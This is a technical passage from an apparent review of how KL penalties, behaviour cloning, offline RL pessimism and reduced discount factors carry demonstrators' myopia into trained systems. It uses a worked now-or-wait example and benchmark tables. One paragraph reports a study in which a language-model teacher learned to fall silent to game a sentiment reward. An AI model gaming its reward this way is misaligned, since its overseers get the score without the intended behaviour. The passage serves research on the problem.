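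### Behaviour cloning as the limit of a strong anchor

As β grows, the factor exp(Q/β) approaches 1 for every action, and the anchored policy approaches μ. A perfect behavioural clone also matches μ, without using a reward, so in the example it waits 7.7% of the time. If developers then make the clone always take its most likely action, a common way to remove noise, it never waits.

The survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) states that an agent that only imitates cannot outperform its demonstrator. The mathematical guarantees for behaviour cloning have the same limit built in, which is easy to miss because they use "horizon" to mean the number of steps in a task, H, rather than how much weight later rewards get. A clone that makes a small mistake early on may end up in a situation the demonstrator never met, make a worse mistake there,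 and drift further away, so mistakes can build up more in longer tasks.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the build-up can be much smaller than earlier theory suggested. Suppose a clone learns from n demonstrations, the total reward for a task is at most G, and the learner picks from N candidate policies that include the demonstrator's own. The older analysis limited the clone's shortfall to something on the order of

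G × H × ln(N/δ) / n

where δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. If every step can pay up to 1, then G equals H and the limit grows with H². Foster and colleagues analyse cloning that minimises the logarithmic loss, the standard method for language models, which penalises the clone according to how improbable it considered the demonstrator's action. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove a limit of

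8G × ln(2N/δ) / n

The new limit has no separate factor of H, the number of steps. If every step earns a reward, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the old limit by 100 but the new one by only 10. If the total reward stays fixed, the new limit doesn't grow. The new limit holds when the same policy, with the same parameters, handles every step, as is usual in practice. The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps, using the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

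Noisy demonstrators are harder to copy. Foster and colleagues show that the error for such demonstrators shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also show that n may still have to grow with H², where H is the number of steps in the task, when every step gives a reward.

All these limits measure how far the clone falls short of the demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues state that they do not assume the demonstrator is optimal. The demonstrator who waits 7.7% of the time earns 1.10 on average by the task's standard, when 2.32 was available. With enough data, the clone is guaranteed to come as close as we like to 1.10, but the guarantee does not cover the remaining 1.22. Better cloning methods and larger datasets remove imitation errors, so the clone copies the demonstrator's myopia more exactly.

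### Anchors in unfamiliar situations

The calculations above treat μ as the demonstrator, but in practice μ is a model trained on a limited record of the demonstrator's behavior. A penalty for departing from the model can be much weaker than a penalty for departing from the person because, as Cohen and colleagues explain, the model is uncertain about what the person would do. Suppose a person would never wait, but the model gives waiting a 1% chance. The KL divergence of always waiting from the person's behavior is infinite, while its divergence from the model is only ln(100), or about 4.6. Training can therefore make the model close to the person, and the penalty can keep the system close to the model, while the system is still far from the person.

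Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives simpler explanations more weight. For each explanation that fits the record, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts that the demonstrator will maximise reward. The record can't rule this variant out because it contains no such event. The variant's program is only slightly longer, so the imitator must give it appreciable weight. The KL penalty for a reward-seeking system that adopts the predicted behaviour therefore depends on the length of the extra program, however long the behaviour continues. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring.

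Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. A copy of the model played a teacher in conversation with a student and earned reward according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers capped the total KL divergence for each 256-token conversation at either 10 or 20 units, instead of applying a penalty. With 20 units, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which scored as neutral and avoided the risk of a negative reply. Most of the divergence came in the teacher's first few turns. After that, the unmodified model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When the conversations were longer and the total limit stayed the same, silence was at least as frequent.

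A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour that the reference model would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers behave this way even that often. The experiment supports the claim that a system can add to its divergence once by switching to a simple pattern, and then add little more by following it. It doesn't test the claim that the patterns with the highest reward are generally simple. The theorem applies to an imitator that no one could build, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

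A system may therefore inherit less of its demonstrators' time horizon in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. "Always wait" is a very simple pattern, so if the reward favours waiting, a system in a new situation might incur a one-time penalty to switch to it, as the silent teacher did, and avoid the repeated penalty of 12.8β. But the anchor also weakens for everything else, including the demonstrators' good sense about gambles. The system then follows its reward, so it is patient only if the reward favours patience.

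Rudner and colleagues found the opposite problem in robotics. They studied neural networks that imitate an expert's movements by predicting an average movement and a spread around it. Away from the demonstrations, the spread collapsed toward zero, when it should have widened because the network had no evidence there. The penalty for a given departure grows with the inverse square of the spread, so halving the spread roughly quadruples the penalty. The anchor was therefore strongest where the imitator's predictions were worst, and training became slow and unstable. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, fixed this in simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

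The two results can both hold because imitators differ. Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator remains uncertain about what the demonstrator would do in new situations, and the language model they tested seems to share some of this uncertainty. Rudner and colleagues' networks were trained on a small number of expert demonstrations and were overconfident. A robot anchored to such a network could persist in a short-sighted movement in a situation where no demonstrator had acted. The short-sightedness would then be an artefact of the imitator, though an observer might easily mistake it for a habit inherited from the demonstrator.

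Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the demonstrator allows, and asks a human for help when these probabilities don't add up to 1. They prove that, with high probability, a penalty for departing from this imitator is at least as strong as one for departing from the person. This is useful for preventing dangerous actions that no demonstrator would take, but it would also hold the system to the demonstrator's impatience at least as firmly as anchoring to the person directly. No practical version of the imitator exists yet.

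### Penalties in current language-model training

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used KL penalties toward a model that predicts human text. Since then, some developers who publish their methods have dropped the penalty from at least part of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, describes removing it as "a common practice" and found that this did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. *GLM-5* (2026) drops it when training the model to reason, to speed up improvement. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak one, or none, can work better for mathematics.

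Much of this training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. When the reward is hard to fool, training needs less of an anchor. A weaker anchor also makes demonstrators' habits less likely to persist, although rewarding code for passing today's tests can also encourage short-sighted choices.

Removing the penalty can destabilise training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard training method collapsed without a KL penalty when the only reward came at the end of the task, and its errors increased as training went on. But that penalty kept the system close to its own recent behaviour, so it could stabilise training without tying the system to human behaviour.

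Some recent training methods anchor a model to other models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers first trained specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They then trained the final model to minimise its KL divergence from more than ten of these teachers, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage used earlier. GLM-5 ends with a similar stage in which its own earlier versions are the teachers. The formula for the anchored policy still helps explain such methods, but μ now stands for a teacher that has already been through reinforcement learning. The student can copy a short-sighted habit from the teacher only if the habit survived that training, but it can do so without seeing a human demonstration of it.

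GLM-5's developers still use answers written by human experts as anchors for style and quality in general conversation, because training on model-written answers alone tended to produce wordy and formulaic text. Models therefore seem more likely to inherit a demonstrator's short horizon directly in advice and open-ended writing than in mathematics. A short horizon is also harder to notice in advice, because no program can check whether a recommendation will still look wise in five years.

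## Choices missing from the demonstrations

So far, the system has had the correct value of waiting, 2.32. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to estimate that value from recorded results, which may include no examples of waiting.

Large datasets can still have such gaps. The more consistent demonstrator from the previous section (τ = 0.05) waits about once in 20,000 choices. The probability that 10,000 recorded choices include no example of waiting is

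(1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

It takes about 60,000 choices to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. If the 3 never appears in the records, a learner confined to them won't benefit even if the developer set the reward correctly and chose γ = 0.95.

### Why offline methods avoid unfamiliar actions

A neural network that estimates values will produce a number for any action, including actions it has never seen. Some of these estimates are too high and some too low. The learner picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick overestimated ones. A learner that could try the action would soon correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018).

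The problem appeared in experiments with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. A standard algorithm did much worse than the agent that had collected its data, even when both learned from the same records. When the data came from an expert, the algorithm soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates grew out of control.

In the example, a network that has seen only "now" might value "wait" at −5 or at 40. If it guesses 40, the learner waits, which happens to be the right choice. The same kind of error could just as easily lead it to choose "gamble", which is worth nothing. Offline methods therefore need some rule that keeps them near the data.

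### Restricting choices and lowering values

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), restricts the actions the learner can consider. A model trained on the records proposes several actions that resemble what demonstrators did in similar situations. BCQ may adjust each one slightly, then takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method is close to behaviour cloning when it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

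Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when each action has a fixed result, an exact version of the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. This policy does at least as well as the demonstrator from any recorded situation. But it can still be completely myopic, because if every recorded choice is "now", the policy can only choose "now".

Variety in the data greatly helps offline methods outperform the demonstrator. BCQ far outperformed an expert who acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise, because the data included alternatives to compare. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline methods failed to outperform the demonstrator when all the data came from a single policy.

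Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, leaves every action available but lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar ones. During training it reduces the values of actions that the learner currently favours and raises the values of actions in the record. For a single choice, with exact estimates, a policy that always takes action a gets the score

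Q(a) − w × (1/μ(a) − 1)

where μ(a) is the share of records that contain a, and w is the strength of the correction. Always waiting beats always taking "now" if w is below 0.11 for the noisier demonstrator (τ = 0.2), but for the more consistent one w must be below 0.00007. The KL penalty in the previous section depends on the logarithm of an action's rarity, so its threshold differed only fourfold between the two demonstrators. CQL's correction depends on the rarity itself, and its threshold differs by a factor of about 1,700.

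CQL still does much more than copy its demonstrators. Kumar and colleagues report that it was the only method they tested that beat behaviour cloning on several datasets collected from people. They also show that the correction can be weaker when each situation has more data. Neural networks complicate the formula too, because they can apply what they learn about one action to similar ones.

Pessimistic value iteration makes the caution depend on the number of examples. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, work backwards from the last step of a task and give each action the value

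estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − uncertainty penalty

The penalty typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Suppose it is 2/√n for an action with n examples. "Now" has thousands of examples, so it is still worth about 0.98. "Wait" is worth 0.32 with one example, 0.91 with two and 1.17 with three. The learner therefore needs at least three examples of waiting to choose it, and 10,000 choices by the more consistent demonstrator have only a 1.4% chance of containing that many.

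This caution is justified because an action tried only once may look excellent by luck, and a learner that picks the best average will often be misled by it. Jin and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty removes this problem. The remaining loss is at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path, and they show that no method can eliminate the loss that comes from poor data on that path. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that online learners instead add a bonus to uncertain actions to encourage exploration. Subtracting the penalty makes an offline learner avoid poorly recorded actions even if they are very valuable. Lowering the discount factor can also act as a form of pessimism, though it changes how the learner weighs the future as well.

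### How much coverage patience needs

Coverage is the extent to which the data include the situations a good policy would encounter and the actions it would take in them. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure it with a coefficient, C*. For each pair of situation and action, they divide how often it would occur under the best policy by how often it appears in the data. C* is the largest of these ratios. It equals 1 when the data come from the best policy itself, and it has no upper limit.

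In the example, the best policy always waits, so C* is 1 divided by the share of choices that are "wait". The table compares the two demonstrators.

| | Noisier demonstrator (τ = 0.2) | More consistent demonstrator (τ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that are "wait" | 7.7% | 0.005% |
| Expected examples in 10,000 choices | About 770 | 0.5 |
| Chance that "wait" is among ten BCQ proposals | 55% | 0.05% |
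| Coverage coefficient C* | 13 | 20,000 |

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, for a single choice, a pessimistic learner's loss is on the order of √(C*/N), where N is the number of recorded choices. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner needs about 1,300 recorded choices from the noisier demonstrator, or about 2 million from the more consistent one, to reduce its loss to a tenth of the range of rewards.

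They also find that choosing the most common action works better than pessimism when the best action makes up more than half of the data. Its expected loss then shrinks exponentially with more data. No single setting of the pessimistic method is optimal both in this case and when good actions are rarer, so the developer needs to know which case applies to choose the best setting. This is hard to judge for human experts. A developer who wrongly assumes that they usually make the best choice would pick the most common action, "now", and more data would make that mistake more likely.

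### Combining partial records

A learner can sometimes find a patient plan that nobody carried out from start to finish. Suppose that some records go from A to B and exit there for a reward of 1. Others start at C, go through B and D, and reach a goal worth 3. No record goes from A to the goal. Dynamic programming, which works out values from the end of a task backwards, finds the route anyway:

- At D, the next step pays 3.
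- At B, exiting pays 1, while going on to D is worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85.
- At A, going to B is worth 0.95 × 2.85 = 2.71, compared with 0.95 for people who exit at B.

A clone that uses its starting point copies the exits every time. A clone that uses only its current position exits as often as people at B did, so it sometimes reaches the goal by chance. BCQ and pessimistic value iteration can find the full route if each step has enough examples.

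The people who exit in this example must be more short-sighted than the demonstrator who discounts at 0.7. That demonstrator would continue from B, valuing that choice at 2.1, while someone who looks only one step ahead would exit.

Combining records helps only if somebody has taken each step. In the version of the example where the system must choose to wait five times, demonstrators wait 7.7% of the time at each step. Of 10,000 records, about 770 include a first wait, 60 a second and 5 a third. The expected number with a fifth is 0.03. Dynamic programming can't fill this gap, because everyone starts at the same point and most leave early. Records of people who join partway through would help. For example, a programmer might take over a half-finished repair and complete it.

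Even random behaviour can supply the missing steps. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained a job-scheduling system on randomly generated solutions. With four options at each of ten steps, a random schedule matches the best one about once in a million attempts, but useful pieces of the best schedule turn up much more often. The results were consistent with the learner joining the start of one schedule to the end of another. For this purpose, random choices can be better data than those of skilled people who all stop early.

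### When combining succeeds

Experiments generally support the distinction between imitating sequences and learning values. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trained models only on records of mediocre performance. The versions that learned by imitation never beat the best recorded return, while the version with value learning did. *QHyer* (2026) shows a maze in which different policies had collected data in different regions. IQL, an established value-based method, reached the goal by joining segments from several regions. The *Deep Reinforcement Learning* textbook draws a similar contrast with the Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded sequences that match a requested return and may fail to produce a good combination that no record contains.

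But most real tasks have so many details to track that two records almost never reach exactly the same situation, as they did at B. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant crawling on paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path rarely does. When records don't meet exactly, the learner has to judge whether two situations are similar enough to join.

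They tested this with agents that moved boxes around a grid. In one test, agents practised moving boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonal quarter, which takes two such moves. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. An agent might take one box to the final quarter while others were still halfway, which created an arrangement it had never seen in training. In another test, agents practised with some boxes already in place and then had to move all of them. They did much better on this test.

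Bortkiewicz and colleagues also compared methods that update each value from the estimate for the next step, as in the A–B–D calculation, with methods that learn only from the total reward of whole runs. The first group did slightly better, but both could combine experience, and network size mattered more than the choice of method. The agents collected their own data during training, so the results may not carry over to offline learners, which can't test a join before relying on it.

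Some recent methods build the joins explicitly. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) considers a robot learning to fold laundry from one demonstration that folds the sleeves well and another that folds the bottom well. The method looks for short connections between such segments and checks whether the robot could get from one to the other. *ASTRO* (2025) creates new joined records using a model of how the environment responds to actions, and reports substantial gains on OGBench, a benchmark with complex movements and varied demonstrators.

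Joining parts of different human records can be a mistake even when the combined route is physically possible. People who exit at B may differ from those who continue in ways the records omit, just as football records might omit the age of a team's quarterback. If they exit because they could not get through D, the route worth 2.71 is not available to them, and a learner that combines the records would wrongly treat their good judgement as short-sightedness.

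### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Staying close to the data can influence an agent's behaviour more than the reward does. Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to measure this influence in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They took standard datasets and replaced the true reward with zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward, then scored the trained agents on the original task.

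The table gives scores for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic methods, on simulated robots. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Robot and data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-skill policy | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-skill and expert policies | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

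In the first row, an agent rewarded for doing the task badly did it better than an agent with the correct reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way the data were collected. A hopper's run ends when it falls, so the longest runs in the medium-skill data are also the best. A pessimistic learner avoids situations the data don't cover, so it stays upright and keeps hopping. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises its given reward subject to staying within the data.

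The half-cheetah results fit the explanation. Every half-cheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so the reward has to separate good runs from bad ones, because staying within the data does not. The hopper data from many policies are an intermediate case. They include several ways to keep going, some much better than others, so a wrong reward does more damage.

The true reward slightly influenced the agents given wrong rewards, because the researchers used true scores to choose among up to four settings for each agent. The effect also depends on the method. With the medium-skill hopper data, CQL scored 85.0 with the true reward, 89.0 with the negated reward and only 36.9 with random rewards. The robot data came from computer policies, so these experiments do not measure how strongly human habits would have the same effect.

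With a short-sighted demonstrator, the concern is the reverse case, in which the reward is correct but the data are biased towards the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning would then fail. They studied helpful biases, so their warning rests mainly on theory, but the now-or-wait example shows how this failure could happen. If the data contain no examples of waiting, recalculating the rewards with γ = 0.95 doesn't add any. Li and colleagues similarly say that new reward labels cannot easily correct social biases in data.

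Their results also change the case for collecting varied data. Variety makes a learner more sensitive to its reward, which is a disadvantage when the reward is wrong but useful when the reward is right and the demonstrators are impatient.

The survival instinct could even favour patience if waiting keeps a record going and "now" ends it, but this depends largely on how the developer records the ending. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid looks for a key and avoids lava. Runs that touch lava end early, and the learner gives short runs pessimistic values, so it finds the key even with wrong rewards. Reaching the key is recorded as staying there forever, so success doesn't look like an early end. The learner would therefore avoid "now" if the developer recorded it as an early end, like touching lava, but not if the developer recorded it as a completed goal.

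### Records that end before the payoff

A dataset can contain plenty of patient choices and still leave out their rewards. Suppose that some logs stop four steps after the choice, so waiting appears to earn nothing, as it did under the short evaluation window. If the learner treats them as complete, and a share f of the waiting records continue to step five, it estimates the value of waiting as

f × 2.32

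The learner prefers "now" whenever f is below 43%. The coverage coefficient does not reveal this error, because the data contain many examples of waiting. Adding data with the same cut-off reduces the learner's uncertainty around the wrong value. An uncertainty penalty that shrinks with the number of examples therefore disappears just when caution is needed.

Marking these records as cut short instead of finished can fix the problem if some other records are complete. After four steps of waiting, the reward of 3 is one step away and worth 2.85. Dynamic programming can learn this value from the complete records and assign it to the point where the others stop. Discounting it back four steps gives 2.32 again. The grid-world rule of assuming the worst about short runs would have the opposite effect here, because the short runs are the unfinished waits.

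Li and colleagues' experiments also show that removing a few final steps from a record can sharply lower one method's score and hardly affect another's. They kept the true reward but deleted the steps in which the hopper fell. With the data from many policies, CQL's score dropped from 79.7 to 4.4 and IQL's from 61.0 to 6.1, while ATAC's barely changed, from 101.5 to 99.4. They suggest that the missing endings made training unstable for CQL and IQL. The test doesn't measure myopia directly, because the deleted outcome was a loss rather than a delayed reward.

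If a hospital trains a system to decide when to discharge patients, and its records stop at discharge, the data will include the cost of an extra day in bed but not the readmission that day prevents. Linking each stay to later admissions would help, but adding other hospitals' records would not if those also stop at discharge. The patients whose stays are linked would also have to resemble the rest. If the hospital could trace mainly those who came back with complications, both early and late discharge would look worse than they are, and the comparison between them could be wrong in either direction.

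## Cautious learners that shorten their own horizon

A developer who cares about distant results may still train a system to give them little weight. Distant rewards are the hardest to estimate from limited data, because an error at any step carries over into the total. Lowering the discount factor during training reduces the influence of these estimates. The true discount factor, γ, still defines the task, but the learning algorithm uses a lower one, γ_train. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common in mobile health, medicine and education, sometimes with a γ_train of zero, so that only the immediate reward counts.

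In the now-or-wait example, the training value of waiting is 3 × γ_train⁵, so the system chooses "now" once γ_train drops below about 0.80. This happens even if every demonstrator was patient and the data include thousands of examples of waiting. A system trained with γ_train = 0.7 ranks the options as a demonstrator who discounts at 0.7 would.

### Estimation error and bias

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work out a limit on how much a learner can lose by the true standard. They assume pessimistic value iteration, the method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

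K/(1 − γ_train)² + (γ − γ_train)/[(1 − γ_train)(1 − γ)]

where K is larger for more complex tasks and, apart from logarithms, grows with the square root of C/N. N is the amount of data, and C is a coverage coefficient much like C*, which is high when the data rarely contain what the best policy would do.

The first term limits the estimation error. Lowering γ_train from 0.95 to 0.80 makes it 16 times smaller. The second term limits the bias from training on the wrong objective. This term is zero when γ_train equals γ and 15 when γ_train is 0.80, while the highest possible return is 20. Hu and colleagues note that this second limit is usually very loose in practice.

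A little algebra shows how the best compromise depends on the data. Let h be 1/(1 − γ_train), a rough measure of the training horizon in steps. With γ = 0.95, the limit becomes

Kh² + 20 − h

which is smallest at h = 1/(2K). Four times as much data therefore doubles the best horizon, until it reaches the true value of 20 steps. Making C four times larger halves it. C* was far higher for the more consistent demonstrator, so data from a consistently impatient person also call for a shorter training horizon. This calculation ignores the logarithms and minimises a guarantee instead of the actual loss, so it gives the direction of the effect but not a setting to use.

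### Planning for disturbances

Hu and colleagues also show that a lower discount factor is equivalent to planning for a kind of worst case. Suppose that at every step there is a probability ε that a disturbance sends the system to the worst possible state, whatever it has just done. An action's value is then

reward + γ(1 − ε) × (expected value of the next state) + γε × (value of the worst state)

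The last term is the same for every action in every state, so removing it doesn't change which actions are best. The remaining problem is ordinary planning with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ.

At γ = 0.95, the threshold of 0.80 corresponds to an ε of about 0.16, which gives about a 43% chance of five steps without a disturbance. A learner that uses a higher ε takes the reward of 1. Hu and colleagues prove that if ε is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, a lower discount factor can provide a performance guarantee without any other form of pessimism. As the amount of data grows, the training discount factor approaches the true one.

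Rathnam and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy is the same whether the disturbances lead to a bad state, a random one or even the best one, as long as the destination doesn't depend on the state or action. A lower discount factor therefore means assuming that current actions have less influence on what happens later, which doesn't require expecting bad luck.

Lowering γ_train is a poor substitute for caution about unfamiliar actions. If the faulty reward of 4 for "gamble" arrives at once, even a γ_train of zero leaves it unchanged, while removing all the value of waiting.

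### When a lower discount helped

Hu and colleagues tested the trade-off on randomly generated tasks with 900 states, ten actions in each and a true discount factor of 0.95. Half of the state-action pairs were missing from the data. The learner was a simplified version of BCQ, which considers only actions that resemble recorded ones, and the researchers made it wrongly admit some unrecorded actions. Across 100 tasks, training with a lower discount factor brought value estimates closer to the true values. The best discount factor for training fell as the learner admitted more unrecorded actions.

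They then used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, to train simulated robots. Each dataset in the table has 50 runs by a medium-skill policy, with or without 100 added fragments of random behaviour. TD3+BC is a reinforcement learning method with a behaviour-cloning term. The lower discount factor is 0.95, except for BCQ on the hopper, where it is 0.9. Scores run from roughly 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

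| Robot and data | BCQ at 0.99 | BCQ, lower | TD3+BC at 0.99 | TD3+BC, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, no random fragments | 59.6 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker, 100 random fragments | 18.6 | 52.1 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper, no random fragments | 52.8 | 40.3 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper, 100 random fragments | 1.0 | 41.6 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| Half-cheetah, no random fragments | 40.2 | 42.1 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
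| Half-cheetah, 100 random fragments | 35.4 | 36.4 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The lower discount factor lowered the walker's score by eight to ten points with clean data, but with noisy data it prevented a collapse in performance for both the walker and the hopper. It made little difference to the half-cheetah. In a separate test, the best discount factor for TD3+BC rose as the researchers added more medium-skill runs, as the theory predicts.

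Lowering the discount factor helped SAC-N most. This method has no cloning term and relies on many separate value estimates. On expert data from a simulated hand handling a pen, it scored 97.1 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 3.6 at 0.99. It scored almost nothing at either setting on a task of moving an object to a target. Hu and colleagues present these as tests of a lower discount factor without other pessimism, but they also list ensembles of value estimates among existing conservative methods, so the gains may not come from the discount factor alone.

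These benchmarks are a weak test of the harm a shorter horizon can do. A robot that walks well now is usually in a good position to keep walking, so early and late rewards seldom conflict. Hu and colleagues also tested mazes with a reward only at the goal. In the large maze, the learner scored 45.7 with a discount factor of 0.98 and 37.8 with 0.99. But the maze has no smaller reward near the start, like the one "now" offers, that could draw a short-sighted learner away from the goal.

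Hu and colleagues also found that the best discount factor was generally higher when the cloning term was stronger. A developer who strengthens the anchor may therefore also need to raise γ_train to keep the system from being more cautious than the data require.

### Too much correction where data are plentiful

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that lowering the discount factor acts as regularisation, which means restraining a model so that it doesn't fit the accidents of a small dataset. They studied temporal-difference learning, which updates a state's value from the reward received and the estimated value of the next state. Training with γ_train gives the same estimates as training with γ and adding the penalty

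λ × (estimated value)², where λ = (γ − γ_train)/(2γ_train)

after rescaling the rewards and the size of each update. The penalty shrinks large estimates, whether they come from luck or from a real delayed reward. It applies each time a state appears in the data, so it has less effect on rarely visited states. In experiments on small grids with a true discount factor of 0.99, a lower one helped most when there were few recorded runs and when the data covered the states evenly.

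Rathnam and colleagues show why uneven data are a problem. Suppose a learner counts where each action has led and uses the counts to predict what will happen next. To avoid relying too much on a few observations, a developer can add imaginary ones spread across all possible outcomes. Lowering the discount factor leads to the same policy as adding

n × (γ − γ_train)/γ_train

imaginary observations to an action with n real ones. With γ = 0.95 and γ_train = 0.80, this is about 0.19n. In 10,000 choices by the noisier demonstrator, "now" would get about 1,730 imaginary observations and "wait" about 144. The correction is largest for the action that needs it least.

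One of their tests, River Swim, resembles the choice between "now" and "wait". A swimmer can drift downstream to a small reward or struggle upstream to a larger one. Adding the same number of imaginary observations to every action gave much better policies than lowering the discount factor.

Their remedy sets ε separately for each state and action, using

ε = c/(c + n)

where c is larger when the action's outcomes are more random. If c is 1.4, ε is 0.32 after three observations and less than 0.005 after 300. An action that always leads to the same state needs no correction. The remedy did better than a lower discount factor in their three small test environments. In a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, it came close to the best result without tuning, while methods with one setting for all actions could do much worse if the setting was wrong. But c has to come from the same limited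 data, and a version that adjusted values directly, without predicting outcomes, did worse than using one fixed setting.

Another approach is to let the system learn a different discount factor for each state. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *AdaGamma* that this can perform very badly, because a learner can reduce its measured error by relying less on estimates of the future. They allowed discount factors from 0.900 to 0.999. One training method, which checked errors on held-out data, ended up with an average of 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three test environments. On a simulated humanoid it scored 616, against 5,371 with a fixed discount factor. Wang and colleagues' own method, which compares each one-step estimate with rewards added up over several steps, scored 6,908. These systems could collect new data as they learned, but an offline learner cannot.

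### When patient actions are also rare

Two kinds of caution lower the value a learner assigns to patient actions that demonstrators rarely take. An uncertainty penalty does this because the data contain few examples of these actions, and a lower discount factor does it because their rewards come late.

The two kinds of caution can reinforce each other or partly cancel out. In the earlier example, the uncertainty penalty was 2/√n for an action with n examples. A developer might keep this penalty unchanged when lowering the discount factor. But in Hu and colleagues' theorem, the penalty also shrinks, in proportion to 1/(1 − γ_train), because a shorter horizon limits how large the error can be. The table shows how many examples of waiting the learner needs in each case, if it has about 10,000 examples of "now".

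| Training discount factor | Value of waiting before the penalty | Examples needed, penalty unchanged | Examples needed, penalty reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.32 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 1.77 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 1.33 | 33 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Lowering the discount factor slightly can therefore make the learner more willing to wait, but only if the developer also reduces the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the chance of finding enough examples in 10,000 choices by the more consistent demonstrator is 1.4%. At 0.90, the chance rises to about 9% with the reduced penalty but falls to about one in a million with the original penalty.

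### Shorter horizons in imitation

A discount factor can matter even when a system has no reward to maximise. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) studied methods that learn from one expert run and a larger set of mixed-quality runs. These methods try to match how often the expert visits each situation and what the expert does there, rather than copying each action separately. The discount factor controls how much later mismatches count.

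Ahn and colleagues derive a similar trade-off between bias and errors in predicting the results of actions. But when they lowered the discount factor in two existing methods, DemoDICE and SMODICE, performance on the hopper got steadily worse. The methods gave less weight to later steps in the learner's behaviour but counted every step of the expert's equally, and this mismatch grew as the discount factor fell.

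The researchers fixed this by starting more of the learner's simulated runs at later points in the recorded runs, to balance out the extra weight on early steps. The corrected method worked well across a wide range of discount factors. With about a tenth of the data, its best discount factor was below 0.99 for three of the four robots, all but the half-cheetah. A shorter horizon can therefore help a system imitate from limited data, but an accurate imitation still includes any short-sighted choices the expert made.

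### Longer steps instead of a lower discount

Developers can also reduce long-range errors without giving later rewards less weight. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps of four difficult robot tasks. All the methods failed completely at the hardest task, moving eight cubes. The researchers attribute much of this failure to errors that build up as each value estimate relies on the next. One of their remedies is the n-step return, which adds up n recorded rewards before using an estimate for what follows. In a test with no discounting, a learner using 64-step returns coped better with longer tasks than one that used an estimate after every step.

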